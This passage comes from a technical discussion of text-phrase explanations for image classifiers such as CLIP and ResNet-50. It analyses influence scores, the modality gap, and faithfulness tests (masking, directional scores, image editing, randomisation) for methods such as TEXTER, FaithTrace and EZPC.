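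| Phrase | Similarity to picture | Similarity to "cat" | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| striped fur | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.645 |
| visible claws | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.662 |
| litter box | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.713 |

"Striped fur" and "visible claws" are equally close to the class name, but the phrase that fits the picture better has less influence. "Litter box" ranks first because its text vector is slightly closer to the vector for "cat", even though the picture shows no litter box.

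This isn't an accident of the chosen numbers. Differentiating the formula with respect to $v\cdot t$ shows that a better match with the picture lowers the influence whenever

$$v\cdot t < \frac{v\cdot u_c}{t\cdot u_c}$$

provided that $t\cdot u_c$ is positive. In this example, the limit is $0.30/0.70 \approx 0.43$, well above the 0.2 to 0.3 that CLIP typically gives even to good matches. Applied to CLIP, the influence score would therefore rank phrases mainly by how close their wording is to the class name. That is almost the list that Sammani and Deligiannis compile for the class without looking at the picture. The result answers the question about sensitivity correctly, since moving the image vector towards "litter box" would indeed raise the "cat" score. It would be a poor explanation of why CLIP chose "cat" for this photograph.

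### Adding presence to the ranking

The simplest remedy is to use only candidates that describe the picture, such as the 30 phrases from the generative image-text model. "Litter box" would then be unlikely to appear. But such a model can list typical features that the picture doesn't show, and a list of only 30 phrases is more likely to miss the real evidence.

A presence threshold keeps the larger bank and discards phrases whose similarity to the picture is too low. One fixed value won't suit every phrase, because some phrases score higher than others on nearly every picture. It's safer to require that a phrase match this picture clearly better than an average one. Phrases for things a picture can't show, such as "distinctive ribbit sound", could still pass.

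Multiplying influence by presence comes closer to measuring a phrase's contribution. In the example, the products are 0.161 for "striped fur", 0.107 for "litter box" and 0.099 for "visible claws", so the visible feature now ranks first. But if "cushions" has a similarity of 0.30 to the picture and 0.62 to "cat", its influence is 0.556 and its product is 0.167, which puts it ahead of "striped fur". Because CLIP gives all these phrases a fairly similar influence, the product ranks them mainly by presence, and the problem of whole-image matching returns.

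Explaining the margin between "cat" and "sofa" removes this shared similarity. "Cushions" should then have a negative influence because it is closer to "sofa". A practical procedure would keep only phrases with a positive influence on the margin, then multiply each influence by how much the phrase's similarity to the picture exceeds its average. No published experiment has tested this combination.

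### The offset between text and image vectors

CLIP's influence scores are so similar partly because of the modality gap between its text and image vectors. A step from an image vector towards any phrase therefore includes a shared movement towards text in general. Writing $t = \mu_T + t'$, where $\mu_T$ is the average text vector, splits the first term of the influence score into

$$k_c\cdot t = k_c\cdot\mu_T + k_c\cdot t'$$

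The term $k_c\cdot\mu_T$ is the same for every phrase but differs between classes. For CLIP, where $k_c$ is the text vector $u_c$, this term is large and positive. Even "metal hull", with an assumed similarity of 0.60 to "cat" and 0.10 to the picture, would have an influence of 0.573 on the "cat" score, so a positive influence would not show that a phrase supports the class.

The same offset could plausibly bias FaithTrace's directions for ordinary classifiers. Their class weights come from pictures alone, so the offset could raise or lower a score. One result suggests that it often lowers the score. When Yamauchi and colleagues drew phrases at random from the bank for the predicted class, the influence score was negative in 62% to 86% of cases, depending on the classifier, even though the phrases were written to describe that class or the picture itself.

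Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, show that movement along the offset can favour some of CLIP's classes over others. They shifted the image and text vectors towards each other along $g$, the difference between the two averages. Before the vectors are rescaled, the only part of the resulting change in a picture's class scores that depends on the class is proportional to $-g\cdot u_c$. With a strong shift, this number had an average rank correlation of 0.74, across ten datasets, with how many pictures CLIP assigned to each class. Subtracting it from the scores made the predictions less concentrated on a few classes. This suggests that influence scores for different classes may not be comparable until the offset has been removed, although the experiment didn't involve explanations.

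To test the hypothesis, an experimenter could centre the phrase vectors by subtracting the average text vector from each, rescale them to length 1 and recompute the influence scores. If the offset is responsible, random phrases from the class's own bank should have negative scores less often and score clearly higher than phrases from an unrelated class's bank. Calculating the influence of $\mu_T$ itself would be even quicker, since it measures the shared movement directly.

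The average image vector should also be subtracted from the aligned image vector. *TextME* (2026) centres both image and text vectors, on the grounds that this removes the offset and keeps the shared meaning. Tokas and colleagues subtract only the text average, which is enough for them because they rank pictures for a fixed phrase, and the remaining offset adds the same amount to each picture's score. FaithTrace ranks phrases for a fixed picture, so the remaining offset would add a different amount to each phrase's score.

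Fewer negative scores after centring would confirm that the directions share an unwanted component, but the gap between text and images might not be its source. A photograph is usually a strong example of its predicted class, so a step in almost any other direction may lower the class score. The results for misclassified pictures fit this explanation: for ResNet-50, random phrases had a negative influence in 65% of them, compared with 86% in the main sample. The other four classifiers showed smaller differences in the same direction. Replacing the phrases with CLIP's vectors for other photographs of the same class could separate the two explanations. If steps towards those photographs lower the score just as often, the gap between text and images is not the cause.

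Centring is better suited to diagnosis than to routine use. Sato and colleagues draw this conclusion for classification because the effect of centring on CLIP's accuracy varied between datasets. Tokas and colleagues found similarly mixed effects when they used CLIP to find and hide concepts. Without their other preprocessing step, subtracting the average text vector reduced agreement with their reference values from 0.41 to 0.37 on faces but raised it from 0.27 to 0.33 on everyday scenes.

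## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Researchers can't observe faithfulness directly, so they test an explanation's consequences. A test can check whether the evidence behind the explanation affects the class score, or whether the phrase correctly names that evidence. Most published measures check only one of these, and some compute nearly the same quantity that one of the competing methods uses to choose its phrases.

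### Similarity to a picture

The weakest measures check how well the phrases match a picture. In their TEXTER paper, Yamauchi and colleagues put the class name and the top three phrases into one sentence and compute its CLIP similarity to a reference picture, a number known as the CLIP-Score. These are the scores for a ResNet-50:

| Reference picture | Random phrases | Text-To-Concept | TEXTER |
|---|---|---|---|
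| ImageNet photographs | 0.3079 | 0.3174 | 0.3108 |
| TEXTER's concept images, ImageNet | 0.2306 | 0.2309 | 0.2376 |
| TEXTER's concept images, PASCAL VOC | 0.2050 | 0.2073 | 0.2271 |

Each method wins when the reference picture is the one it matches phrases to. Text-To-Concept chooses phrases that resemble the photograph, while TEXTER chooses phrases that resemble its concept image. The test almost repeats each method's own ranking, except that it uses CLIP's image encoder instead of the classifier's aligned features.

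Yamauchi and colleagues prefer concept images because a description of the scene can score well on similarity to the photograph whether or not the scene affected the prediction. This objection is fair, but concept images can also mislead. If TEXTER selected the wrong units, its concept image would show the wrong evidence, and phrases that matched it would still score well. Yamauchi and colleagues acknowledge that measures of this kind don't directly test whether the classifier used the evidence.

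They also used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to make a picture from the phrases, and compared it with the reference picture in two further ways. With the ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Text-To-Concept again scored higher when the references were photographs, and TEXTER when they were concept images. These results add little independent support because the reference pictures are the same as before.

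The differences are harder to interpret because the sentence includes the class name, which matches the photograph whatever the phrases are. This helps explain why random phrases score only 0.0095 below the winner. Removing the class name would show more clearly what the phrases contribute, but the test could still only detect phrases that don't fit the picture, such as ones that mention a sound or a missing body part.

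### Covering the region a phrase names

A masking test changes the image and measures the effect on the classifier. Yamauchi and colleagues use CLIPSeg, a model that scores how well each part of an image fits a phrase. They add regions to a blank image (insertion) or remove them from the original (deletion), best-fitting first, and average the target class's score over the steps. Zhao and colleagues applied the same tests to heat maps, whereas Yamauchi and colleagues use a phrase to order the regions.

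The table gives results on PASCAL VOC. Higher is better for insertion, and lower is better for deletion.

| Classifier and test | Random phrases | Text-To-Concept | TEXTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, insertion | 0.4822 | 0.4810 | 0.4901 |
| ResNet-50, deletion | 0.2999 | 0.3080 | 0.2797 |
| DINO ResNet-50, insertion | 0.5077 | 0.4977 | 0.5494 |
| DINO ResNet-50, deletion | 0.3383 | 0.3380 | 0.2880 |

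TEXTER had the best result in both tests for all five classifiers, while Text-To-Concept was slightly worse than random phrases in both tests on the ResNet-50. These results are better evidence for TEXTER than its CLIP-Scores, because none of the methods chooses phrases by masking.

However, the photographs often contain several objects and the phrase bank covers every predicted class, so a method can do well just by naming something on the right object. For the class "person", "hairstyle" leads CLIPSeg to the person, while "steering wheel" leads it to the car. The results are evidence that TEXTER can choose phrases for the target class, but they are weaker evidence about whether hair, rather than the face or the clothes, raised the score.

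Masks can't settle that finer question when two phrases describe the same region. If $M_t$ is the mask for phrase $t$, with 1 for covered pixels and 0 for the rest, the score after deletion is

$$F_c\big(x \odot (1 - M_t)\big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The phrase enters this formula only through its mask. Yamauchi and colleagues give the example of "snake body" and "scaly texture", which both lead to a mask over the whole snake. Suppose one classifier recognises snakes by their outline and another by their scales. Covering the snake removes both features, so both phrases pass for both classifiers, although each phrase is right for only one of them. Masking also favours features with a clear location. A relation between two objects, such as one bird feeding another, has no region of its own.

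People can draw the masks by hand instead of generating them with CLIPSeg. Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek (2024), in *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification*, tested a system that explains a ResNet-18's classifications in several sentences. The system selects the ten most influential neurons using layer-wise relevance propagation and names them with MILAN, a tool that describes the pictures that activate a neuron. GPT-4 then turns the names and the neurons' approximate positions into text.

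In one test, annotators used white rectangles to cover the parts of the picture that the explanation mentioned, up to half the picture's area. In another, they covered everything except those parts. The baselines were an image-captioning model and NLX-GPT, which learned to write explanations from human examples.

| Explanation | Prediction changed after covering | Prediction changed after keeping only the named parts |
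|---|---|---|
| Image captioning | 50% | 80% |
| NLX-GPT | 60% | 84% |
| Wojciechowski and colleagues | 88% | 66% |

A good explanation should give a high number in the first column and a low one in the second, so the new system does better on both tests. But its explanations are much longer and list several positions, such as "the lower half" and "the bottom-right corner". Annotators who follow a longer list may cover more of the picture in the first test and keep more of it in the second. That would improve both results even if the positions were poorly chosen. Covering random rectangles of the same total area would show how much of the advantage comes from length. The classifier was also only 41.4% accurate on ImageNet, so many of its predictions may have been easy to change.

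Wojciechowski and colleagues also asked annotators to read each explanation and choose, from a list of MILAN descriptions, up to five neurons to switch off. Switching off these neurons changed 66% of predictions, compared with 20% for captions and 19% for NLX-GPT. The result confirms that the selected neurons matter but, like LAD's insertion and deletion scores, it doesn't test whether they are named correctly.

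### Moving the classifier's features

Yamauchi and colleagues argue for testing phrases inside the classifier, where "snake body" and "scaly texture" can have different directions even if they share a mask. Their directional score for a phrase is the influence score FaithTrace uses to rank phrases. They measured this score for each method's top phrase on 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

| Method | ResNet-50, mean | ResNet-50, share negative | DINO ViT-S/8, mean | DINO ViT-S/8, share negative |
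|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random phrases | −0.041 | 0.855 | −0.027 | 0.787 |
| Text-To-Concept | 0.014 | 0.390 | 0.003 | 0.487 |
| TEXTER | 0.031 | 0.254 | −0.008 | 0.625 |
| FaithTrace | 0.060 | 0.036 | 0.047 | 0.042 |

FaithTrace could not have lost this comparison. For each photograph, it picks the phrase $t^{*}$ with the highest influence score in the bank $B$, so any phrase $t$ that another method picks from the same bank must satisfy

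$$I_c(t) \;\le\; \max_{t' \in B} I_c(t') = I_c(t^{*})$$

This holds for every photograph and therefore for the average. FaithTrace also has the lowest possible share of negative scores, because its top phrase can have a negative score only if every phrase in the bank does. Its share is 0.036, which means that for 3.6% of the photographs, none of the 130 phrases in the bank raised the ResNet-50's class score by this measure.

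The other rows are more informative, because Text-To-Concept and TEXTER don't select phrases by influence. We can rescale the means so that random phrases score 0 and FaithTrace's phrases, which we treat as the best available, score 1. On the ResNet-50, Text-To-Concept then scores 0.54 and TEXTER 0.71. On DINO ViT-S/8, Text-To-Concept scores 0.41 and TEXTER 0.26, so TEXTER's advantage depends on the classifier. Rescaling also helps when comparing classifiers, since the raw scores depend on the scale of each network's features and class scores. FaithTrace's raw mean is 24 times as high on DINO ResNet-50 (1.425) as on the ResNet-50, but this doesn't mean its explanations are 24 times as faithful.

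### Larger steps and the influence curve

The directional score describes very small changes. For larger changes, Yamauchi and colleagues use an influence curve, which measures the target's lead over its closest rival. They first compute the margin and turn it into a confidence between 0 and 1:

$$m_c(z) = F_c(z) - \max_{j \neq c} F_j(z), \qquad q_c(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m_c(z)}}$$

They then move the features by a distance $\alpha$ along the phrase's direction $d_t$ (insertion) or against it (deletion):

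$$\Delta^{\text{ins}} = q_c(z + \alpha d_t) - q_c(z), \qquad \Delta^{\text{del}} = q_c(z) - q_c(z - \alpha d_t)$$

Both numbers should be positive for a supporting phrase. The six steps range from 1% to 32% of the length of the feature vector. The table shows the sum of the changes over the six steps, averaged over the photographs and each method's top three phrases.

| Method | ResNet-50, insertion | ResNet-50, deletion | DINO ResNet-50, insertion | DINO ResNet-50, deletion |
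|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random phrases | 0.0018 | 0.0090 | −0.0401 | 0.1043 |
| Text-To-Concept | 0.0002 | 0.0096 | −0.0559 | 0.0975 |
| TEXTER | 0.0099 | 0.0220 | −0.0424 | 0.1379 |
| FaithTrace | 0.0323 | 0.0479 | 0.0734 | 0.3290 |

The curve adds information because it includes the rival classes. On DINO ResNet-50, TEXTER's top three phrases had a positive mean directional score of 0.393, yet moving towards them lowered the confidence on average. Many of these phrases probably raise a rival's score more than they raise the target's. For example, they may describe birds in general when the classifier has to choose between two species.

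A positive deletion value means little unless it clearly exceeds the value for random phrases. Random phrases have positive deletion sums on both classifiers, although most have negative directional scores. This happens because, with a linear last layer, each class's score changes linearly along any straight line. The margin is the target class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, so its graph can bend only downwards. The conversion to confidence also flattens near 1. For a predicted class, a step in one direction therefore never adds more confidence than the same step in the opposite direction removes, so the deletion value for any phrase is at least as large as the insertion value.

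The conversion also gives uncertain predictions more weight. A step that raises the margin by 1 raises the confidence by 0.231 if the margin starts at 0, but by only 0.004 if it starts at 5. Photographs with small margins can therefore dominate the average. On the ResNet-50, even FaithTrace's insertion sum of 0.0323 is an average change of only about half a percentage point per step. Reporting changes in the margin as well as the confidence would avoid this distortion.

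FaithTrace isn't guaranteed to score best on the influence curve, but it has a strong advantage because it ranks phrases by the slope of the class score in the same direction. The influence curve and the directional score also use FaithTrace's aligner, so they test whether a direction matters but not whether the aligner matched it to the right phrase. If the aligner assigned "birdseed" the direction that orange plumage produces in the classifier, FaithTrace would return "birdseed" and score well on both measures.

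### Removing concepts from a score

EZPC splits a reconstruction of CLIP's class score into concept contributions $e_j$, which allows a simpler test. Ozdemir and colleagues subtracted the $n$ largest contributions from the score and measured the drop, using CLIP RN50 on ImageNet-100.

| Concepts removed | Mean drop in score | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.0306 | 5.9% |
| Top 3 | 0.0816 | 9.9% |
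| Top 5 | 0.1263 | 13.2% |
| Top 10 | 0.2256 | 16.9% |
| Random 10 | near 0 | 1.4% |

Ozdemir and colleagues conclude that CLIP causally uses these concepts. The test can't establish this, because it never changes CLIP or the picture. Because EZPC's score is a sum, the drop always equals the total subtracted. This drop must grow with $n$ as long as the contributions are positive, and the ten largest contributions must add up to more than ten random ones. A rotated concept matrix, which gives the same class scores but different contributions, would produce the same general pattern. The share of changed predictions is less predictable, since it depends on how close the rival classes are, but it also describes EZPC's reconstructed score.

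The results show how incomplete a short list of concepts is. Removing the top ten concepts leaves 83% of predictions unchanged. Ozdemir and colleagues also report that an average of 490 concepts per picture each contribute more than 0.01, so together they contribute at least 4.9. The top ten contribute about 0.23 in total, which is less than 5% of the positive contributions on average. The remaining contributions, including negative ones, largely determine the class score.

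In *CLIP-QDA*, Kazmierczak, Berthier and colleagues test classifiers that predict a class from CLIP's similarities to a list of concepts. They remove up to nine concepts in order of importance and measure how quickly accuracy falls. To remove a concept, they replace its value with its average across the classes, which is more realistic than replacing it with zero. They then repeat the test with random dictionary words. A classifier can learn to use these words too, so a good deletion score would confirm that the test measures the order of importance and not whether the words make sense.

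Their second measure, detection, compares the top concepts with a list of correct concepts for each picture. It checks the words, but Kazmierczak and colleagues describe it as measuring faithfulness to the data, not to the model. If a classifier recognises cats by cushions, a faithful explanation would name cushions and score badly because "cushions" isn't on the list.

### Checking where a concept appears

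Localisation tests whether a concept's name fits part of the picture. Ozdemir and colleagues divide each picture into a 7 by 7 grid of patches and compute each patch's activation for a concept to produce a heat map. They tested the maps on photographs of birds with known outlines. For each species, they hand-picked one suitable and one unsuitable concept, such as "a blue-gray body" and "a red face" for the indigo bunting. They measured how often the most active patch fell inside the bird, what share of the total activation fell there, and how well the hottest area overlapped with the outline.

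They report that maps for suitable concepts consistently fell on the bird and that maps for unsuitable ones barely aligned with it. Unlike the removal test, this test could have exposed a column of EZPC's matrix that had lost its meaning. But the outline covers the entire bird, so a "blue-gray body" map that marked only the beak would pass. A harder and more informative test would compare two features of the same bird, each with its own outline.

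The heat map is also the same for every target class, because it multiplies each patch by the concept's column without using the class vector. It can show that EZPC detects a blue-gray body in the picture, but not that this raised the score for "indigo bunting".

### Editing one property of the picture

An image edit can test both the effect and the name, because a person can see what changed and the classifier processes the whole new picture. Penzel and Denzler (2025), in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, use an image-editing model that follows written instructions. By gradually increasing how strongly the model follows an instruction, they produce a series of pictures in which, for example, a dog's fur becomes darker. They then compute the average size of the change in the classifier's output $F$ along the series:

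$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \left|\frac{\partial F(I_x)}{\partial x}\right|$$

where $I_x$ is the picture at edit strength $x$ and $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of strengths. Taking absolute values prevents a rise and a later fall from cancelling out. Since random fluctuations can also produce a high value, Penzel and Denzler compare it with the values from 10,000 random reorderings of the outputs.

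They trained three cat-and-dog classifiers: one on ordinary pictures, one on dark cats and light dogs, and one on light cats and dark dogs. The table shows the results of darkening the fur or the background in a photograph of a dog.

| Training pictures | Fur, average change | Fur, prediction changed | Background, average change | Background, prediction changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0099 | no | 0.00060 | no |
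| Dark cats, light dogs | 0.0109 | yes | 0.00006 | no |
| Light cats, dark dogs | 0.0110 | yes | 0.00013 | no |

The edits correctly identify fur colour as much more important than the background. All six effects were statistically significant, including the tiny background effects, so significance alone doesn't show that a property matters. The average change for fur is also nearly as large for the ordinary classifier as for the biased ones. The classifiers differ in whether the prediction changed, so showing the whole curve is better than showing a single average. Repeating the fur edits on ten photographs of cats gave similar results.

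Penzel and Denzler also tested CLIP ViT-B/32, without an editing model. They photographed a toy elephant, giraffe and stegosaurus on a turntable and compared each photograph with ten text descriptions. On average, the similarity to the correct class was highest when the animal stood sideways and lowest when it faced towards or away from the camera. The other classes scored highest near those low points. Orientation therefore affects both the class score and the margin, which no heat map or bank of body parts would have suggested.

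Editing an image can separate the effects of phrases when masking can't. A user could test "scaly texture" by smoothing the snake's skin while preserving its outline, and test "snake body" by changing the outline while preserving the skin. A user can estimate a visible feature's contribution by removing it, and test the classifier's sensitivity to a missing feature by adding it. The published tests of TEXTER and FaithTrace don't include edits of this kind.

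The method can test only properties that somebody has already thought of, so it's better at checking explanations than at finding them. Editing models also make mistakes. An instruction to remove a cat's whiskers might blur the whole face, and the score would fall because of the blur. Penzel and Denzler recommend inspecting the edited pictures. A comparison edit of similar size, such as slightly changing the cat's ears, would also show how much the score falls when the editing model merely redraws part of the face.

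### Changing the classifier

In a randomisation check, the user replaces some of the classifier's learned weights with random numbers and produces the explanation again for the same picture. If the explanation stays the same, it can't depend on what those weights had learned.

According to the formulas in earlier sections, randomizing only the last layer's class weights would leave the rankings from Text-To-Concept and, for a fixed phrase list, LAD unchanged, because neither method uses those weights. TEXTER and FaithTrace both use the class score, so their rankings should change. The corresponding check for CLIP is to replace the class's text vector, which would change EZPC's contributions but not raw attention maps or SpLiCE's weights.

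An explanation can sound sensible even when the classifier's class weights are random. If FaithTrace explains "cat" for such a classifier, it still has to choose from the bank written for "cat", so it will probably return something like "striped fur". This check should therefore compare the original and new phrase rankings, averaging over several sets of random weights. Two unrelated rankings of 130 phrases share at least one of their top three only about 7% of the time, so much greater overlap would suggest that the class weights have little effect on the explanation.

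The results of randomising the image encoder are harder to interpret for methods that use an aligner. The old aligner no longer fits the new features, so almost any explanation would change. A newly fitted aligner may recover some information about colours and textures that random layers preserve. Passing either check is only a minimum requirement, because an explanation can depend on the weights and still be wrong.

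Training classifiers with known differences gives a more demanding test. Penzel and Denzler's classifier, trained on dark cats and light dogs, was 93.9% accurate on pictures with those colours and 45.8% accurate when the colours were reversed, so it had learned to rely on fur colour. Given the same photograph and phrases, a faithful method should rank fur colour higher for this classifier than for the ordinary one. This tests the names an explanation gives as well as the effects it reports, because the experimenter knows in advance which phrase should rank higher. Nicolson and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment had a similar design.

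### A protocol for comparing methods

A fair comparison of methods that retrieve phrases needs four things.

1. **A shared bank.** Every method should choose from one merged list, including any features suspected of misleading the classifier.
2. **A random baseline.** The comparison should include the average score of many random draws from this bank. Where it's possible to score every phrase, the best available score gives a ceiling, as in the rescaled directional scores above.
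3. **A measure that no compared method optimises.** The table shows which methods have an advantage on each measure.
4. **Error bars.** These should reflect variation between photographs and, where a method or its bank involves randomness, between repeated runs.

| Measure | Method with an advantage | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the photograph | Text-To-Concept | Effect on the score |
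| Similarity to the concept image | TEXTER | Effect on the score |
| Masking the named region | None of the three retrieval methods | Differences between features in the same region |
| Directional score, influence curve | FaithTrace | Whether the phrase names the direction |
| Removing concept contributions | EZPC | Effect on CLIP itself |
| Editing the named property | None | Side effects of the edit |

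A reasonable way to compare Text-To-Concept, TEXTER and FaithTrace is to edit the feature that each method's top phrase names and measure the change in the margin. The person or model making the edits shouldn't know which method supplied the phrase. A phrase that names nothing visible should count as a failure to identify evidence in the picture, because excluding such phrases would favour methods that often return them. Masking takes less effort than editing and can cover more photographs, so edits can be reserved for phrases that refer to the same region.

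Sample size matters more for some published results than for others. On the ResNet-50, 39.0% of Text-To-Concept's top phrases and 25.4% of TEXTER's had a negative directional score. This gap of 13.6 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, because with 1,000 photographs its 95% margin of error is roughly 4 points if we treat all the results as independent. In the masking test, TEXTER's insertion score was only 0.0079 above random on 100 photographs, and Yamauchi and colleagues give no measure of spread. If the difference between TEXTER and random had a standard deviation of 0.10 across photographs, the margin of error would be about 0.02, more than twice the observed gap.

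Because all the methods explain the same photographs, the experimenter should calculate the difference between two methods on each photograph, then average those differences. The ImageNet sample contains five photographs from each of 200 classes, and photographs of one class may give similar results, so the error bars should come from resampling whole classes. Results can also vary with the concepts in the bank. When Ozdemir and colleagues trained EZPC on random selections of 500 concepts, its agreement with CLIP was 80.95%, with a spread of 1.35 points over three runs. With 3,000 concepts, the spread was 0.26 points.

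## Comparing explanations for several classes in one image

When a classifier mislabels an image, the user can ask for explanations for at least two classes, the predicted class and the correct one. Comparing these explanations is useful only if both draw on the same candidate phrases and each depends on its class.

### Steps for a misclassified picture

1. Write candidate phrases for the predicted class and for the correct class, including phrases about this particular picture for both. Merge them into one bank and add any suspected cause, such as the background.
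2. Rank the bank for the predicted class's score.
3. Rank the same bank for the correct class's score.
4. Rank it again for the margin, the predicted class's score minus the correct class's.
5. Remove the features that the top phrases name, and record how both scores change.

A phrase that ranks high for both classes but has almost no effect on the margin describes evidence the classes share. When phrases are ranked by their effect on the margin, the most likely causes of the mistake are at the top, and the phrases that most favour the correct class are at the bottom.

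FaithTrace needs no extra computation for step 4. The direction $d_t$ that it assigns to a phrase $t$ doesn't depend on the class, so the influence on the margin between classes $c$ and $r$ is the difference of two influence scores:

$$I_{c-r}(t) = \nabla_z(F_c - F_r)\cdot d_t = I_c(t) - I_r(t)$$

Comparing two classes with TEXTER requires a new concept image. With a linear last layer, unit $j$ contributes $a_j(x)\,(w_c - w_r)\cdot d_j$ to the margin between classes $c$ and $r$, where $d_j$ is the unit's decoder column. The user would select the six units with the largest contributions and repeat the optimisation. Subtracting one class's phrase list from the other's would not give the same result, because each list comes from a different concept image.

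### The water snake and the stick insect

In the TEXTER paper, Yamauchi and colleagues carried out steps 1 to 3 for a photograph of a water snake that a classifier had labelled "stick insect". They merged the phrases for the two classes into one bank. TEXTER returned "slender antennae" and "slender body segments" for "stick insect", and "slithering through vegetation" and "venomous look" for "water snake". Text-To-Concept can give only one description per image, so it gave the same one for both classes.

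Both targets used the same bank, so the difference between TEXTER's two lists must come from the method. This shows that TEXTER responds to the target class. Yamauchi and colleagues also conclude that the classifier mistook twig-like fragments in the background for an insect's limbs. This is a reasonable guess, but the phrases alone don't support it. TEXTER draws a picture that strongly activates units associated with "stick insect", and antennae would match such a picture well whether or not the photograph contained twigs.

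To test this further, the user could ask about "stick insect" for a photograph of a water snake on bare rock. If TEXTER returned "slender antennae" again, the phrase would describe the class rather than the twigs. The user could also paint over the twigs in the original photograph and check whether the "stick insect" score falls by more than the "water snake" score.

### Phrases for the losing class

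Yamauchi and colleagues also conclude that cues for "water snake" were still present in the photograph despite the wrong prediction. But TEXTER would have returned phrases for "water snake" in any case. "Slithering through vegetation" could appear in at least three different situations:

- The vegetation raised the "water snake" score, but the evidence for "stick insect" was stronger.
- The photograph shows vegetation, but it had no effect on the "water snake" score.
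- The photograph shows little vegetation, and the phrase describes only what the classifier has learned about water snakes.

The remedy depends on which situation applies. In the first, the classifier detects the right evidence but gives it too little weight relative to the twigs. In the others, the phrase gives no information about how the classifier used this photograph. A presence check can rule out the last situation, and removing the vegetation can distinguish between the other two.

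FaithTrace has a similar problem with classes the classifier didn't choose. A positive influence score means only that more of a feature would raise the class score, so a phrase with a positive score may describe something the image lacks. Such a phrase may help a user who wants to know what would have corrected the prediction, but it isn't evidence that the classifier detected the feature.

### The jay and the little blue heron

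FaithTrace's example of a mistake is a photograph of a jay that the classifier labelled "little blue heron". Yamauchi and colleagues report each method's top phrase with its directional score and influence-curve sums. The directional score measures the effect of a very small step towards the phrase, and the sums measure the effect of larger steps on the heron's lead over its closest rival.

| Method | Top phrase | Directional score | Insertion | Deletion |
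|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-To-Concept | bird in motion | −0.009 | 0.032 | 0.775 |
| TEXTER | foraging behavior | −0.011 | −0.015 | 0.620 |
| FaithTrace | wetland habitat | 0.059 | 0.371 | 1.029 |

"Wetland habitat" is the only one of the three that raises the heron score. If "jay" was the runner-up, the positive insertion sum means that moving towards "wetland habitat" also increased the heron's lead over the jay. The paper doesn't report the influence on the "jay" score, which would be more direct evidence.

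The deletion column is harder to interpret. Moving away from "bird in motion" lowered the heron's confidence by almost as much as moving away from "wetland habitat", even though the negative directional score means the heron's score rose slightly. If the last layer is linear, the confidence can have fallen only because another class's score rose more. A large deletion value for one class may therefore mostly reflect a change in another class's score, which is a good reason to report the change in each score separately.

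Most training pictures of little blue herons show wetlands, so the classifier could have learned to associate the two. That doesn't show that the background of this photograph caused the mistake, and a bank written for the heron would probably contain a wetland phrase whatever the photograph showed. Replacing the background and measuring the margin again would test this directly.

### Results on misclassified pictures

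Yamauchi and colleagues also tested FaithTrace on 100 misclassified photographs for each classifier. For the ResNet-50, the table compares the share of each method's top three phrases that had a negative directional score in this test with the share in their main sample of 1,000 photographs.

| Method | Main sample | Misclassified photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Random phrases | 0.834 | 0.713 |
| Text-To-Concept | 0.464 | 0.253 |
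| TEXTER | 0.335 | 0.183 |
| FaithTrace | 0.078 | 0.007 |

All the methods, including random selection, have fewer negative scores on the misclassified photographs, so this doesn't mean that the methods explain mistakes better. If we rescale the mean directional scores so that random phrases score 0 and FaithTrace scores 1, TEXTER scores 0.69 on the main sample and 0.65 on the mistakes, while Text-To-Concept scores 0.53 and 0.50 respectively.

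FaithTrace's near-zero share is also unsurprising, because FaithTrace selects phrases by the same score. The difference of 7 percentage points between Text-To-Concept and TEXTER is more informative but uncertain. The 95% margin of error would be about 6.6 points even if all 300 phrases per method were independent, which they are not, because each photograph contributes three. On the other classifiers, TEXTER did slightly better than Text-To-Concept on ResNet-18 and DINO ResNet-50, slightly worse on ViT (0.283 against 0.267) and clearly worse on DINO ViT-S/8 (0.623 against 0.497).

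FaithTrace's insertion sum for the ResNet-50 is about four times as high on misclassified photographs as on the main sample (0.138 against 0.032), while its mean directional score is only 1.4 times as high. These photographs tend to have small margins, where a given change in margin changes confidence the most, so most of the increase in the insertion sum probably comes from converting margin to confidence.

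All these numbers concern the predicted class, so they test whether a phrase supports "little blue heron", not whether the same method can explain the "jay" score. The influence curve involves another class, but only the highest-scoring rival, which may not be the correct class. TEXTER's quantitative tests also use the predicted or top-scoring class. The water snake is therefore the only example in either paper of an explanation for a class the classifier did not predict.

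### Pictures with several predicted classes

To study images with several correct labels, Yamauchi and colleagues adapted their classifiers to PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs that often contain several kinds of object. They retrained only the last layer, so the features stayed the same and the existing aligner still applied. Each class has its own sigmoid output, and the classifier predicts every class whose probability is above 0.3.

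Because the threshold is low, some of the explained classes may be more likely absent than present according to the classifier, since a probability of 0.3 corresponds to a class score of about −0.85. Showing the probability beside each explanation would help readers see how much support the class had.

For "person", the phrases described earlier fit the expected pattern, with car parts from Text-To-Concept and hair and facial expression from TEXTER. The other published example is "TV monitor":

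| Text-To-Concept | TEXTER |
|---|---|
| ambient light sensor | high definition display |
| swivel base | flat screen |
| reclining feature | tv stand |

Yamauchi and colleagues say that Text-To-Concept highlights furniture here. "Reclining feature" does sound like a chair or sofa, but many televisions have an ambient light sensor and some have a swivel base. TEXTER's list is clearly better, though this example shows less difference between the methods than "person" does. "Tv stand" may also describe furniture near the screen. The phrase could still be faithful if the classifier learned that stands and televisions appear together. Covering the stand would show whether it affected the classifier's output.

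Yamauchi and colleagues took their PASCAL VOC measurements on 100 photographs, explaining only the top-scoring class in each. The results therefore don't measure whether TEXTER can explain two classes in the same photograph, the ability the examples illustrate.

### Asking what would change the prediction

*Grounding Counterfactual Explanation of Image Classifiers to Textual Concept Space* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023) introduces CounTEX, a method that looks for the concepts that would have to be added or removed to make the classifier choose a given target class instead of the one it predicted. When the classifier has made a mistake, the target is usually the correct class.

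CounTEX gives each concept a direction in CLIP's space by subtracting the text vector of a neutral prompt from that of a prompt with the concept. For "striped", the two prompts are "A photo of object" and "A photo of striped object". The subtraction removes much of the component that all text vectors share. That component may distort FaithTrace's directions.

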